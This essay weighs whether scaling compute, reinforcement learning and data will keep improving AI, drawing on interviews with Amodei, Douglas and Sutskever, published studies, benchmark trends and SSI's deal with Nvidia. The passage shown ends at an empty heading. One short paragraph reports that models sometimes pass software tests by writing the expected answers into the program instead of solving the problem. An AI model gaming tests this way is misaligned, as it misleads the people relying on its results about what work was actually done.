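Douglas considers RL the biggest recent advance. He told Patel that a model can reach expert level if it gets the right feedback, although in 2025 he thought this had been shown conclusively only for competitive programming and mathematics. Amodei says the gains from RL are as regular as those from pre-training. Other companies have published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise by about the same amount each time the training length is multiplied by a given factor, and Amodei says Anthropic sees this pattern on a wide variety of tasks. Anthropic has not published its own curves, so outsiders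 cannot check his claim about the wider range of tasks.

In the largest open study, performance leveled off as compute increased. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics chips to compare training methods, mostly on mathematics problems. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve set by three numbers: the performance ceiling, the steepness of the climb, and the compute at which the model has made half its gain. Curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted the later part well, even for a run of 100,000 hours.

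The finding conflicts with Amodei's account less than it seems. The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight on a chart where each step along the axis multiplies the compute, so a company still in the middle would see steady gains. A success rate also has to level off somewhere because it cannot exceed 100%, but the fitted ceilings were well below that. The best method had a ceiling of about 61% for a model with eight billion weights.

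Many changes to the method affected only how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but some raised the ceiling. Using more precise numbers for the arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from about 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Supporters of scaling can reasonably find this encouraging, because the gains came from engineering and a larger model. However, the study covered only problems with checkable answers, and more compute alone would not have got the original method past about 52%.

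Researchers also dispute whether RL adds abilities or only makes a model use the ones it has more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the RL-trained models did better than the base models they came from. With many attempts, often hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. If a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. RL seemed to make the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, but less likely to produce some rarer ones.

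Douglas gave two replies when Patel raised the Tsinghua result. He believed the experiments had used far less compute for RL than had gone into pre-training, and he thought compute was a decent guide to how much new knowledge a training stage can add. He also pointed to DeepMind's Go and chess programs, which learned to play beyond human level from RL alone. Bricken added that concentrating on sensible actions is most of what a user needs. That is fair for someone who wants a working assistant, since few people can check 256 answers to find the good one, but it doesn't settle whether RL can produce something new.

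*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, tested the first reply. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 RL steps, far more than usual, on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, and on some mathematics tests the range of problems the trained model could solve grew little or not at all. This is decent evidence that the Tsinghua result is not a general limit on RL. But the model was tiny, and it had already learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model. It may therefore have partly had some of the apparently new skills before this training, even though its starting scores didn't show them.

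Even if RL can add abilities, doing so may take a great deal of compute. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, argues this using charts that OpenAI published for o1. On a mathematics contest, letting the model reason for about 100 times longer raised its score from around 20% to around 80%. On the chart for RL training, the score rose only about half as steeply, so the same improvement would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord thinks RL is inefficient because a network gets very little information from each long attempt, whereas pre-training corrects it at every token.

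The cost was easy to overlook while RL was a small part of the budget. Patel roughly recalls Amodei putting RL spending at about $1 million in early 2025, when base models cost hundreds of millions. Increasing RL spending tenfold adds $9 million if it starts at $1 million, but $2.7 billion if it starts at $300 million. Ord estimates that a gain comparable to a whole GPT generation would take something like a millionfold increase in RL compute, which no company could afford.

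His figures come from two charts for one early model, neither of which has numbers on its compute axis. Better RL methods would change the slope, and Khatri and colleagues found large differences between methods. The basic point about information is harder to answer, although a company can partly address it by giving the model feedback on intermediate steps. Douglas described this as a trade between paying people for more detailed feedback and paying for more compute.

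Longer reasoning is cheaper to add because it needs no new training, but the customer pays for it with every question. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the compute cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, reasoning that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A method that is too expensive for ordinary use can therefore become affordable within a few years, provided those improvements continue.

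The results of some tasks are still hard to score. Douglas expects AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it writes a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more steps that somebody can check. Amodei's main technical doubt is also about tasks that are hard to check, and his examples include planning a mission to Mars and making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He says models already transfer skills from checkable tasks to others, and he is "almost sure" this will be enough. Patel objected that this emphasis on checking suggests a lack of faith in how well the models generalize.

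Even on checkable tasks, models sometimes pass a software test without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. Companies can fix the tests one by one, which is the kind of engineering the argument relies on. It is much less clear whether they can do so faster than increasingly able models find new loopholes.

### Whether compute and data can keep growing

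A hundredfold increase in compute takes a little over three years if the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined whether electricity, chip production, data or the time signals take to travel through a network during training would stop this growth. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. On the original Chinchilla exponents, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would cut the reducible error to about a quarter of its earlier level.

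Even if further scaling is feasible, companies may not be willing to pay for it. Amodei explained the risk to Patel using Anthropic's revenue, which had grown tenfold a year to an annualized $10 billion or so at the start of 2026. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But a company has to order its data centres a year or two ahead. If Anthropic bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and growth was only fivefold, it would go bankrupt. He therefore buys less than he would if he were sure of the trend. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's spending plans as cautious compared with those of the largest cloud companies, which were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

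The fourth claim depends partly on customers, because revenue has to rise fast enough to pay for each new round of compute. Revenue could fall short if businesses are slow to adopt AI, even while the models keep improving.

AI companies may run out of text to train on before they run out of money. *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, forecasts that language models will use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. It estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for repeated use of the same text. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Under the scaling laws above, training with a hundred times Qwen3's compute would call for between 340 and 450 trillion tokens, which is more than the central estimate but well within the range.

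The obvious answer is to have models write more text, and the results so far support a limited version of this. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). When the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on the original, and training only on model-written textbooks gave noticeably worse results in many subjects. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues had found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that if each generation of models learns indiscriminately from the previous generation's output, the rarer features of the original data disappear.

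Rephrasing existing text makes it more useful for training, but it can't add facts that nobody wrote down. Data from a model's attempts at a task can contain new information, because a compiler, a proof checker or a laboratory experiment provides results that were not in the model. Genewein and colleagues think such self-generated data, from simulations and the real world, may overcome the data shortage relatively smoothly. This approach works best where feedback is quick and cheap. In biology, as Douglas pointed out, feedback may be delayed by the time a cell takes to grow.

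Douglas and Bricken's argument depends on yet another kind of data, records of people doing their jobs. Douglas imagined what a company could do if it could "pre-train on every screen in America". Such data exists in principle, but much of it is private, and some of what an accountant knows never appears on her screen. Douglas and Bricken compare the data's value with total office salaries and estimate that collecting it would be trivially worthwhile, but they leave out the legal and practical work of persuading millions of employers to hand it over.

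### What the trend lines show

The two best-known measures of overall ability did not flatten in 2025 or early 2026. They probably would have if scaling had stopped working.

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then runs models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. It reports that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. This fits fairly well with Douglas's 2025 prediction that within about a year software agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer, although succeeding half the time on well-defined test tasks is easier than doing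 the engineer's job.

The most recent readings are much less useful. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of METR's current tasks are that long. METR also did not consider its June result for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. This measure can't show whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed.

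The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids running out of hard tasks by combining many benchmarks. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI puts growth since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year, and found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The points have no natural meaning, so a steady rise in the index does not show that usefulness, or closeness to AGI, is rising steadily. The benchmarks also over-represent work that is easy to score.

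Both trends are good evidence against the view that AI progress was about to stall. They are much weaker evidence that nothing new is needed because, like OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, they track progress by date, not by compute. Epoch found that growth sped up around April 2024, when companies were learning to train models to reason at length, and OpenAI released o1 five months later. The change appears on the chart as a somewhat steeper line, which could reflect steady gains from a single recipe or a real advance in o1, without which progress would have slowed.

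The same problem affects forecasts of effective compute, which has grown about tenfold a year partly because algorithms improved. Without better algorithms, a hundredfold increase would take more than three years instead of two. A smooth curve may therefore depend on researchers continuing to find new ideas.

To separate the two, someone would have to train a model with 2022 methods and 2026 compute, then measure how far it falls behind 2026 models. Gundlach and colleagues did something similar with very small networks. At full size, the experiment would be very expensive and produce a model nobody would want to use, so companies have little reason to try it.

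## Ilya Sutskever's argument that something important is missing

Sutskever expects the trend lines to keep rising, but he doubts they lead to a system that learns as well as a person does. He thinks somebody has to find a new principle of learning first. His opinion carries weight partly because he did much to establish the methods he now considers incomplete. He co-authored GPT-3 and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped set off the deep-learning boom. The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* calls him perhaps the most influential proponent of the scaling hypothesis.

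### What he has said since 2023

In 2023, while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever gave Patel an earlier interview, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*. Its subtitle is "Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence", and Patel headed one segment of about nine minutes "New ideas are overrated". Sutskever's later remarks may be less of a reversal than these titles suggest, because headings are a poor guide to what a guest believes, and two others in the same episode are "What's after generative models?" and "Future Breakthroughs".

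In November 2024, after Sutskever had left OpenAI, Reuters paraphrased him as saying that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. His own words, as reproduced in The Obsolete Newsletter, were "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* points out that AI could still improve if pre-training plateaued, since companies also improve their models through later stages of training. OpenAI's figures are now evidence against a lasting plateau even in pre-training, because the error of its base models has fallen much faster since February 2026.

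A month after the Reuters report, Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pre-training as then practised would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to learn from. His argument was about the supply of data, and it left open whether the replacement would be a new principle or another stage added to the existing training method.

He went further in the interview with Patel of 25 November 2025. He divided the recent history of AI into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research, "just with big computers". In the first period, he said, people tinkered and looked for interesting results. Then scaling laws and GPT-3 showed that one recipe worked, and everybody took the word "scaling" as their direction for what to do next. Scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", he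 said, until there were more companies than ideas.

Sutskever counts the discovery that pre-training was a good recipe as a big breakthrough. So his periods don't neatly divide ideas from computing power, as he admits. If somebody finds a much better way to spend the same compute, he thinks it becomes ambiguous whether to call the result scaling.

Several writers, including Ojha in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, took the interview to mean that scaling was finished. Within three days, Sutskever posted a clarification on X. As The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) summarised it, scaling current methods will keep bringing improvements and will not stall, but "something important" will still be missing.

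Sutskever had already told Patel that today's approach "will continue to improve, but it will also not be 'it'", so The Decoder wasn't quite right to describe this as walking back his comments. He had also mentioned, based on posts he had seen on Twitter, that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a sceptical commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, had made the same point from the interview alone.

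Still, the reporters had some excuse. Just before the remark about "it", Sutskever said that what people are doing now would "go some distance and then peter out", which is hard to distinguish from stalling. When Patel asked what stalling out would look like, Sutskever answered that the companies' systems would all be very similar, and that the companies might earn stupendous revenue, though perhaps not profits. These remarks fit together best if he expects current methods to keep producing better and more lucrative products without producing a human-like learner.

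### Good scores and bad judgement

In November 2025, Sutskever was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact was, in his view, "dramatically behind". His example is "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program and the model writes it. When the user points out a bug, the model apologises and fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user points that out, the model apologises again and brings back the first bug, and this can go on indefinitely. He finds it strange that a system that can solve difficult contest problems gets stuck like this.

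He offered Patel two explanations. The first, which he called whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded, so that they lose some awareness of what they are doing. The second is that research teams want their next model to score well on tests when it comes out, so they choose RL practice tasks that would help with those tests. Sutskever thinks researchers mostly do this inadvertently.

Practising for the test would do little harm if the practice carried over to other work, so the explanation also requires that the models generalize poorly. Sutskever illustrates this with two students of competitive programming, one who practised for 10,000 hours and one who practised for 100. The model is a more extreme version of the first, because its makers collect every contest problem ever set, generate variations on them and train on those as well. Patel asked what the second student had been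 doing before her 100 hours of practice. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate.

This describes the difference without explaining it. Patel suggested that pre-training might amount to 10,000 hours of practice on every subject, because the material is already in the data. In that case, a model's broad range of abilities would not be evidence that it generalizes well. Sutskever only partly agreed. He said it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pre-training data, and so hard to tell whether a given mistake comes from a gap in the data or from something deeper.

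The puzzle has less dramatic explanations. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* suggests that the tests may be measuring the wrong thing, in which case researchers should devise better ones before drawing conclusions about learning. The economic half of the puzzle has also weakened. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year when Sutskever spoke, and businesses take time to adopt any new tool. The returning bug is an anecdote. Sutskever didn't say how often it happens, and companies can train against a fault this familiar. He would presumably reply that such training adds one more kind of practice, which is what he was complaining about.

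As Patel describes the choice, a company can either keep widening the range of practice tasks until it includes judgement about code, or look for a method that lets a model learn judgement from the tasks it already has. Amodei thinks the first approach will eventually lead to broad generalization, as it did with pre-training, while Sutskever is looking for a method of the second kind.

### Value functions, and a man who couldn't choose his socks

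One candidate for the missing ingredient, raised early in the interview, is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that she has made a mistake before the game ends. Similarly, if a model spends a thousand steps on one approach to a proof and then concludes that it is hopeless, the model could learn at once that choosing that approach was a mistake, without waiting for the score on a finished solution.

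Patel said DeepSeek had reported a difficulty with its R1 model. A long attempt at a problem can go in so many directions that it may be hard to learn which intermediate positions are promising, particularly in programming, where a wrong idea often leads to a right one. Sutskever called this doubt a lack of faith in deep learning. He expects companies to use value functions in future, if they aren't already.

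He connected the idea with a medical case he had read about. A man suffered brain damage, from a stroke or an accident, that took away his emotions. He remained articulate, solved little puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he became extremely bad at making decisions. Choosing a pair of socks took him hours, and he made very poor financial choices. Sutskever suggests that emotions may form part of a human value function that evolution built in. They are fairly simple, and in his view this is why they still work in a world so unlike the one in which they evolved. (He allows for exceptions. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, guides people badly when food is everywhere.)

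The case is suggestive at most. Sutskever retold it from memory, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* asks whether the man had lost all emotion or only some of it, and whether the injury had also damaged parts of the brain that reasoning needs. If those parts were damaged, his trouble with the socks would show little about emotions.

Sutskever expects a value function to make RL more efficient, but he thinks companies could get the same results without one, "just more slowly". He told Patel that the fundamental problem is that models generalize much worse than people, though people often retell his comments on value functions as his answer to what AI lacks.

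The difference in speed can still matter a great deal. If Ord is right that a large gain from RL might take a millionfold increase in compute, that gain could be affordable only with a value function. But the value function would then be necessary only because training without it is too expensive.

Later in the interview he seemed to give value functions a larger role. Asked how a teenager learns to drive without a teacher scoring every move, he said that she has a value function, an immediate sense of how badly she is doing, and that in people this sense is extremely robust. The two statements are compatible if robustness is what matters most, because a learner's estimate of how it is doing is useful in a new situation only if the estimate itself generalizes. A value function trained by today's methods might be as unreliable in unfamiliar situations as the model it is supposed to guide,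 in which case adding one would not solve the main problem.

### The argument from mathematics and programming

Sutskever's central argument is that people have a better method of learning than today's models, and that making the models larger won't supply it. People learn new skills from little data and with little supervision, and what they learn holds up in unfamiliar situations. Evolution could explain this for some skills, but people also learn mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people must have a better way of learning, and not only useful knowledge they are born with.

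He states most of this more tentatively. He told Patel that people's skill in a subject that arose recently is an indication that "people might just have better machine learning, period".

On the first step, Sutskever says that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data used in pre-training and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make. Patel adds that people are also easier to teach. A junior researcher can pick up a senior colleague's way of working by seeing her code and hearing how she thinks, without a series of scored exercises. Few researchers dispute that some such gap exists, although its size depends on what counts as data.

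Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain much of people's ability to sense and move. Our ancestors needed to move well, as squirrels do, so people may be born with an "unbelievable prior" for it (a prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing any data). He thinks the same is probably true of vision. At five, he was excited about cars and could already recognise them well enough to drive, although a child of that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. This weakens the example of the teenage driver, which is why his argument depends on mathematics and code.

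But evolution can help people learn a subject that didn't yet exist. It may have given them a sense of quantity, a feeling for space, a habit of looking for causes and a strong tendency to imitate people who seem competent. These general-purpose learning biases could all make algebra easier to learn, even though mathematics is too recent for knowledge of it to be built in.

Sutskever could reply that a set of such biases is what he means by a better learning method. The disagreement would then be about how complicated that method is. A small group of researchers might find it if it comes down to one principle. But if it consists of a hundred separate tricks that evolution accumulated over hundreds of millions of years, there may be no single idea to discover, and companies might end up reproducing the tricks one at a time.

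The size of the human genome gives Sutskever some support. It has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, which comes to roughly 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up more than 2,500 times as much space. Whatever people inherit through their genes must therefore be fairly compact, though 750 megabytes is still plenty of room for a hundred tricks.

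Another passage in the interview weakens his inference. Sutskever finds it mysterious that people are born caring about their standing in society. A liking for a smell is easy to build in, because the genome only has to connect a sensor to a reward. No sensor detects social standing, which the brain has to work out from many clues, yet evolution seems to have made people care about it reliably and quite recently. He considered whether evolution marks a fixed location in the brain as the thing to care about, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. He told Patel that he knows of no good explanation. But if evolution can build in something so abstract by means that nobody understands, it is hard to rule out that it also built in something that helps with mathematics.

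People's difficulty with mathematics also complicates the argument. Almost every child learns to walk and recognise faces without lessons, while algebra takes years of schooling and many people never get comfortable with it. This is roughly what we would expect if inherited preparation explained much of why walking and recognising faces come easily. People could still have a better general learning method than models do, but it would account for less of what makes them impressive.

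Comparing a child with an untrained network may also be unfair, because evolution shaped the child's brain over a very long time, while the network begins with random weights. Perhaps pre-training does for the model what evolution did for the child. If so, the fair test is how quickly a pre-trained model learns something new, for instance from a few examples in its prompt. Sutskever partly accepts this. He describes pre-training as an attempt to fill the role of both evolution and childhood, but adds that evolution might have an edge.

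His choice of mathematics and coding as examples gives him a decent answer here. Pre-training data includes an enormous amount of both, while human evolution involved neither. If pre-training is the model's equivalent of evolution, the model starts with a much better inheritance in these subjects than any child. If it still needs more practice than a student to master a new branch of mathematics, inherited knowledge could hardly be the reason. Whether it does need more would have to be measured, and Sutskever offered no measurements in the interview.

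The last step is the weakest. Even if people do have a better method, it doesn't follow that larger models will never learn as well as people do. A gap measured in 2025 might narrow as networks grow, just as GPT-2 did things that GPT-1 could not. Or a model might keep its inferior method and make up for it with more experience than a person could acquire in a lifetime. Sutskever treats human learners as proof that "it can be done", and they do prove that a physical system can learn this way, but they can't show which artificial systems will.

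Sutskever added the caveat that human neurons may "do more compute than we think". He raised this as a possible obstacle, since an artificial system might then need far more computing power to match a brain. The caveat also undermines his argument. If each neuron does as much computation as hundreds of artificial ones, the brain may learn well partly because it is such a large computer, and scale would explain some of the advantage that he attributes to a better principle.

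According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, his NeurIPS talk a year earlier treated an artificial neuron as equivalent to a biological one. He argued from this that a ten-layer network should be able to do any mental task a person can do in a tenth of a second. The commentary calls this extraordinarily dubious. By 2025, he was treating the equivalence as an open question.

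The argument makes it fairly plausible that a better way of learning exists. It gives much weaker support to the claim that AGI requires one, because that depends on how far a poor learner can get with enormous amounts of practice. Sutskever's only direct answer to that question is his belief that another 100-fold increase in scale wouldn't transform everything.

### The eager 15-year-old

Sutskever disagrees with people like Amodei partly about what to build. He thinks two terms, "AGI" and "pre-training", have misled the field. "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as a program that could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but do nothing else. People wanted the opposite, a machine that could do everything. Pre-training seemed to be the way to get one, because it improved models at everything more or less uniformly. Sutskever told Patel that together the two terms overshot the target,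 because no human being can do everything either.

Sutskever proposes something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager to go but knowing rather little at first. Its owners would send it to be a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job by trial and error. Patel restated this as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed. Such a system's education would start at release, so nobody could fully judge it on the day it came out.

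Both men think this could have very large effects. Patel pointed out that copies of one learner could work in every occupation at once and then pool what they had learned, which people can't do. He said the combined system might become superintelligent in practice without improving its own code. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, and that countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. He didn't expect one company's learner to take over every job, because each company would use a great deal of compute to become excellent at something and rivals wouldn't want to repeat that work. Patel objected that this seems inconsistent with a machine that can learn anything. Sutskever called the objection valid but said his intuition was still against it.

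Given this target, his claim that current methods won't be "it" is narrower than it sounds. A model trained separately for hundreds of occupations might meet the economic test for AGI, and Sutskever could still say it isn't the learner he has in mind. He and Amodei could agree about much of the next five years and still disagree about whether an idea is missing.

Sutskever said "5 to 20" years when asked how long it would take for a system to learn as well as a human and then become superhuman, which means between 2030 and 2045. He gave no probabilities or calculation. Many supporters of scaling would accept some dates in that range, and 2030 is earlier than one might expect from someone who says that nobody knows how to build such a system.

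*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks this combination. It argues that although Sutskever admits he is talking about systems "we don't know how to build", he speaks for most of the interview as if somebody will certainly build them, and soon. The complaint is fair about dates. The existence of people is a good reason to think that a human-like learner is possible, but not to expect one by 2045. His unpublished work may give him grounds for optimism, but readers can't check them.

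### How much compute it takes to prove an idea

If progress depends on ideas, a small company might beat a large one. Sutskever says testing an idea takes much less compute than building the best possible system. He and his colleagues trained AlexNet on two graphics chips (GPUs). The transformer's inventors used between 8 and 64 GPUs from 2017, which he reckons equal about two of today's. He also doesn't think developing o1's reasoning took the most compute in the world.

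Sutskever said that in the 1990s some researchers had pretty good ideas but only had enough computing power for tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He argues that computers have since become so powerful that a lack of ideas now holds research back more than a lack of chips does. He accepts that more compute helps in building the best system, and that it becomes one of the main differences between companies when they all use the same approach.

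Patel replied that the transformer didn't become famous straight away, and that researchers adopted it as it kept working at higher levels of compute. Sutskever agreed. So a laboratory with 50 ideas may need a lot of compute to find out which is the next transformer. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, so the smallest test would have greatly understated it. An idea could also do well in a small test and then stop working at larger scale.

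Sutskever said that SSI had enough compute for research, even though it had raised only $3 billion in total. He argued that larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and need engineers and salespeople for their products. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said that such companies spread this money over many projects and kinds of data.

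That may well be true, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing between ideas. Sutskever came closer to an answer when he talked about taste in research. He looks for ideas that are simple and beautiful and that draw correctly on the brain, such as the artificial neuron, and he calls the resulting conviction a "top-down belief". It keeps a researcher going when an experiment fails, since the failure may only be due to a bug in the code. His work on AlexNet and GPT-3 suggests that his taste is good, but the same conviction would also sustain a researcher whose idea was wrong.

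### SSI and the agreement with Nvidia

Sutskever co-founded SSI in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, planning to build a safe superintelligence without first releasing the usual series of products. By November 2025 he was less firm about this plan, because he thought that timelines might be long and that the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work before the final version arrived. He described SSI to Patel as an attempt to test whether certain ideas about generalization are correct, and said the company had made "quite good progress" over the previous year.

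On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced that it was investing in SSI. According to the release, SSI had spent two years on a new research direction, and Nvidia says it entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access" to that research. Sutskever said that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that a big Nvidia computer would let it do so.

The two companies didn't disclose the sum. *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (Evertiq, 2026) repeats a Reuters report of $5 billion, and by late August Globes reported that SSI had raised $7 billion in total. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI plans to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. It will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, after relying mainly on Google's.

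The deal is compatible with Sutskever's claim that the age of scaling is over. If an age of research succeeds, somebody will scale up what it found, and he was already talking about "scaling the right thing" in 2024. It is less clear what the deal implies about SSI's results. In November 2025 he said the company already had enough compute to convince itself "and anyone else" that its approach was correct, but eight months later he wanted ten times as much. The announcement doesn't show whether the idea had passed its small tests and SSI was ready to build something with it, or whether those tests had not been decisive.

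Outsiders know almost nothing about the idea. When Patel asked how training would have to change, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He revealed slightly more in 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports him saying that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) notes that in two years SSI had released no product and given no public demonstration.

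Nvidia was willing to invest after seeing the research, which is some evidence that SSI has something interesting and the closest thing to an outside review so far. But SSI will now use a great many of the chips Nvidia sells, and the deal also takes a prominent customer away from Google. These benefits could make the investment sensible even if the research has only a modest chance of working.

Sutskever has a commercial interest in arguing that an idea is missing. If scale alone were enough, SSI, with a few billion dollars, would have little hope against rivals that spend far more, so its investors need to believe him. Amodei and Altman have commercial interests too, since their companies raise money on the promise that larger models will be worth the cost. Sutskever's conduct suggests that he means what he says, though that doesn't make him right. When SSI was raising money at a valuation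 of $32 billion, Meta offered to buy it, and he refused. His co-founder Daniel Gross, then the chief executive, left for Meta (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Sutskever says nobody else from SSI went with him.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* guesses that SSI has no wonderful ideas its larger rivals lack, and that secrecy conveniently hides this. The guess is based mainly on precedent. Vicarious and Numenta, two earlier start-ups devoted to fundamental AI research, had little success in turning it into products, and DeepMind took ten years from its founding to produce a model of major practical use. These cases are better evidence of the odds of making money from research than of whether the research is sound.

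SSI could settle some of this without revealing its method. It could let independent testers teach its system and an ordinary language model the same unfamiliar subject from the same small set of materials, and publish how well each did. Sutskever told Patel that when a human-like learner comes out, rivals won't know how it works but will know "that something different is possible".

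## Learning from few examples

Sutskever's argument relies on people learning from far less data than models need. If that gap closes as models get larger, closing it doesn't require a new idea, so the argument depends on both how large the gap is and whether it is shrinking.

### Counting words and counting bytes

Children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on the first round of a competition to train models on that amount. A child has heard or read roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. The language model Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many.

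The report gives a smaller gap, a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which fits slightly older models. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens are about 10,000 times the child's total. The gap grew because companies trained on more text, not because newer models learn less well than Chinchilla. So the ratio partly reflects how much text companies chose to use, which may be far more than a model needs for any one skill.

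The child's word count in this ratio is also uncertain. *AI Learning Efficiency* assumes 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which gives 105 million words by the age of four, but calls this absurdly high and suggests the true figure is 10 to 100 times lower. With those lower figures, comparing the model with a four-year-old, who can already hold a conversation, would put the ratio in the millions. But much of the model's text goes into abilities that no child of four or fourteen has, such as writing software in ten programming languages or summarizing case law in Portuguese.

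Yann LeCun compares bytes instead of words and reaches the opposite result. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child's brain has received:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

That is about 115 terabytes. The model's twenty trillion tokens, at three bytes each, come to 60 terabytes, so the child has had almost twice as much data before learning to read.

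The result depends heavily on the estimated data rate of the optic nerves. In an earlier version, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun used 20 megabytes a second and a text collection of 2 × 10^13 bytes, which put the child ahead by a factor of about 50. In a more recent version, described in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, close to the child's total. The AI researcher François Chollet has put the visual system's real information input at under 1 megabyte a second. At that rate, the child has received less than 58 terabytes, and the model is slightly ahead.

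Byte counts are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. On the corrected scaling law, a model like Chinchilla is uncertain by about 2.8 bits per token, out of the roughly 24 bits the token takes up. The 20 trillion tokens therefore contain only about 7 terabytes that such a model can't predict. A child's view of the living room is also very repetitive, since one second looks much like the next. LeCun answers, according to the summary in TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, that this redundancy makes learning possible. He has a point, because a string of random digits has no redundancy and nobody could learn anything from it. But if the kind of redundancy matters so much, there may be very different amounts to learn from two streams of equal size, and comparing 115 terabytes with 60 is much less informative.

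People who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well without any of those 115 terabytes of visual data. They still have touch and hearing, but general intelligence can't require vision on this scale. Both comparisons also leave out whatever the child inherits through evolution.

The two comparisons differ because the word count leaves out everything the child sees and touches, while the byte count includes vision but counts all bytes as equally useful. If words are the better measure, models need a better way of learning, but if bytes are, they may mostly need richer data, along with a method that can use it.

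### Training on a child's budget

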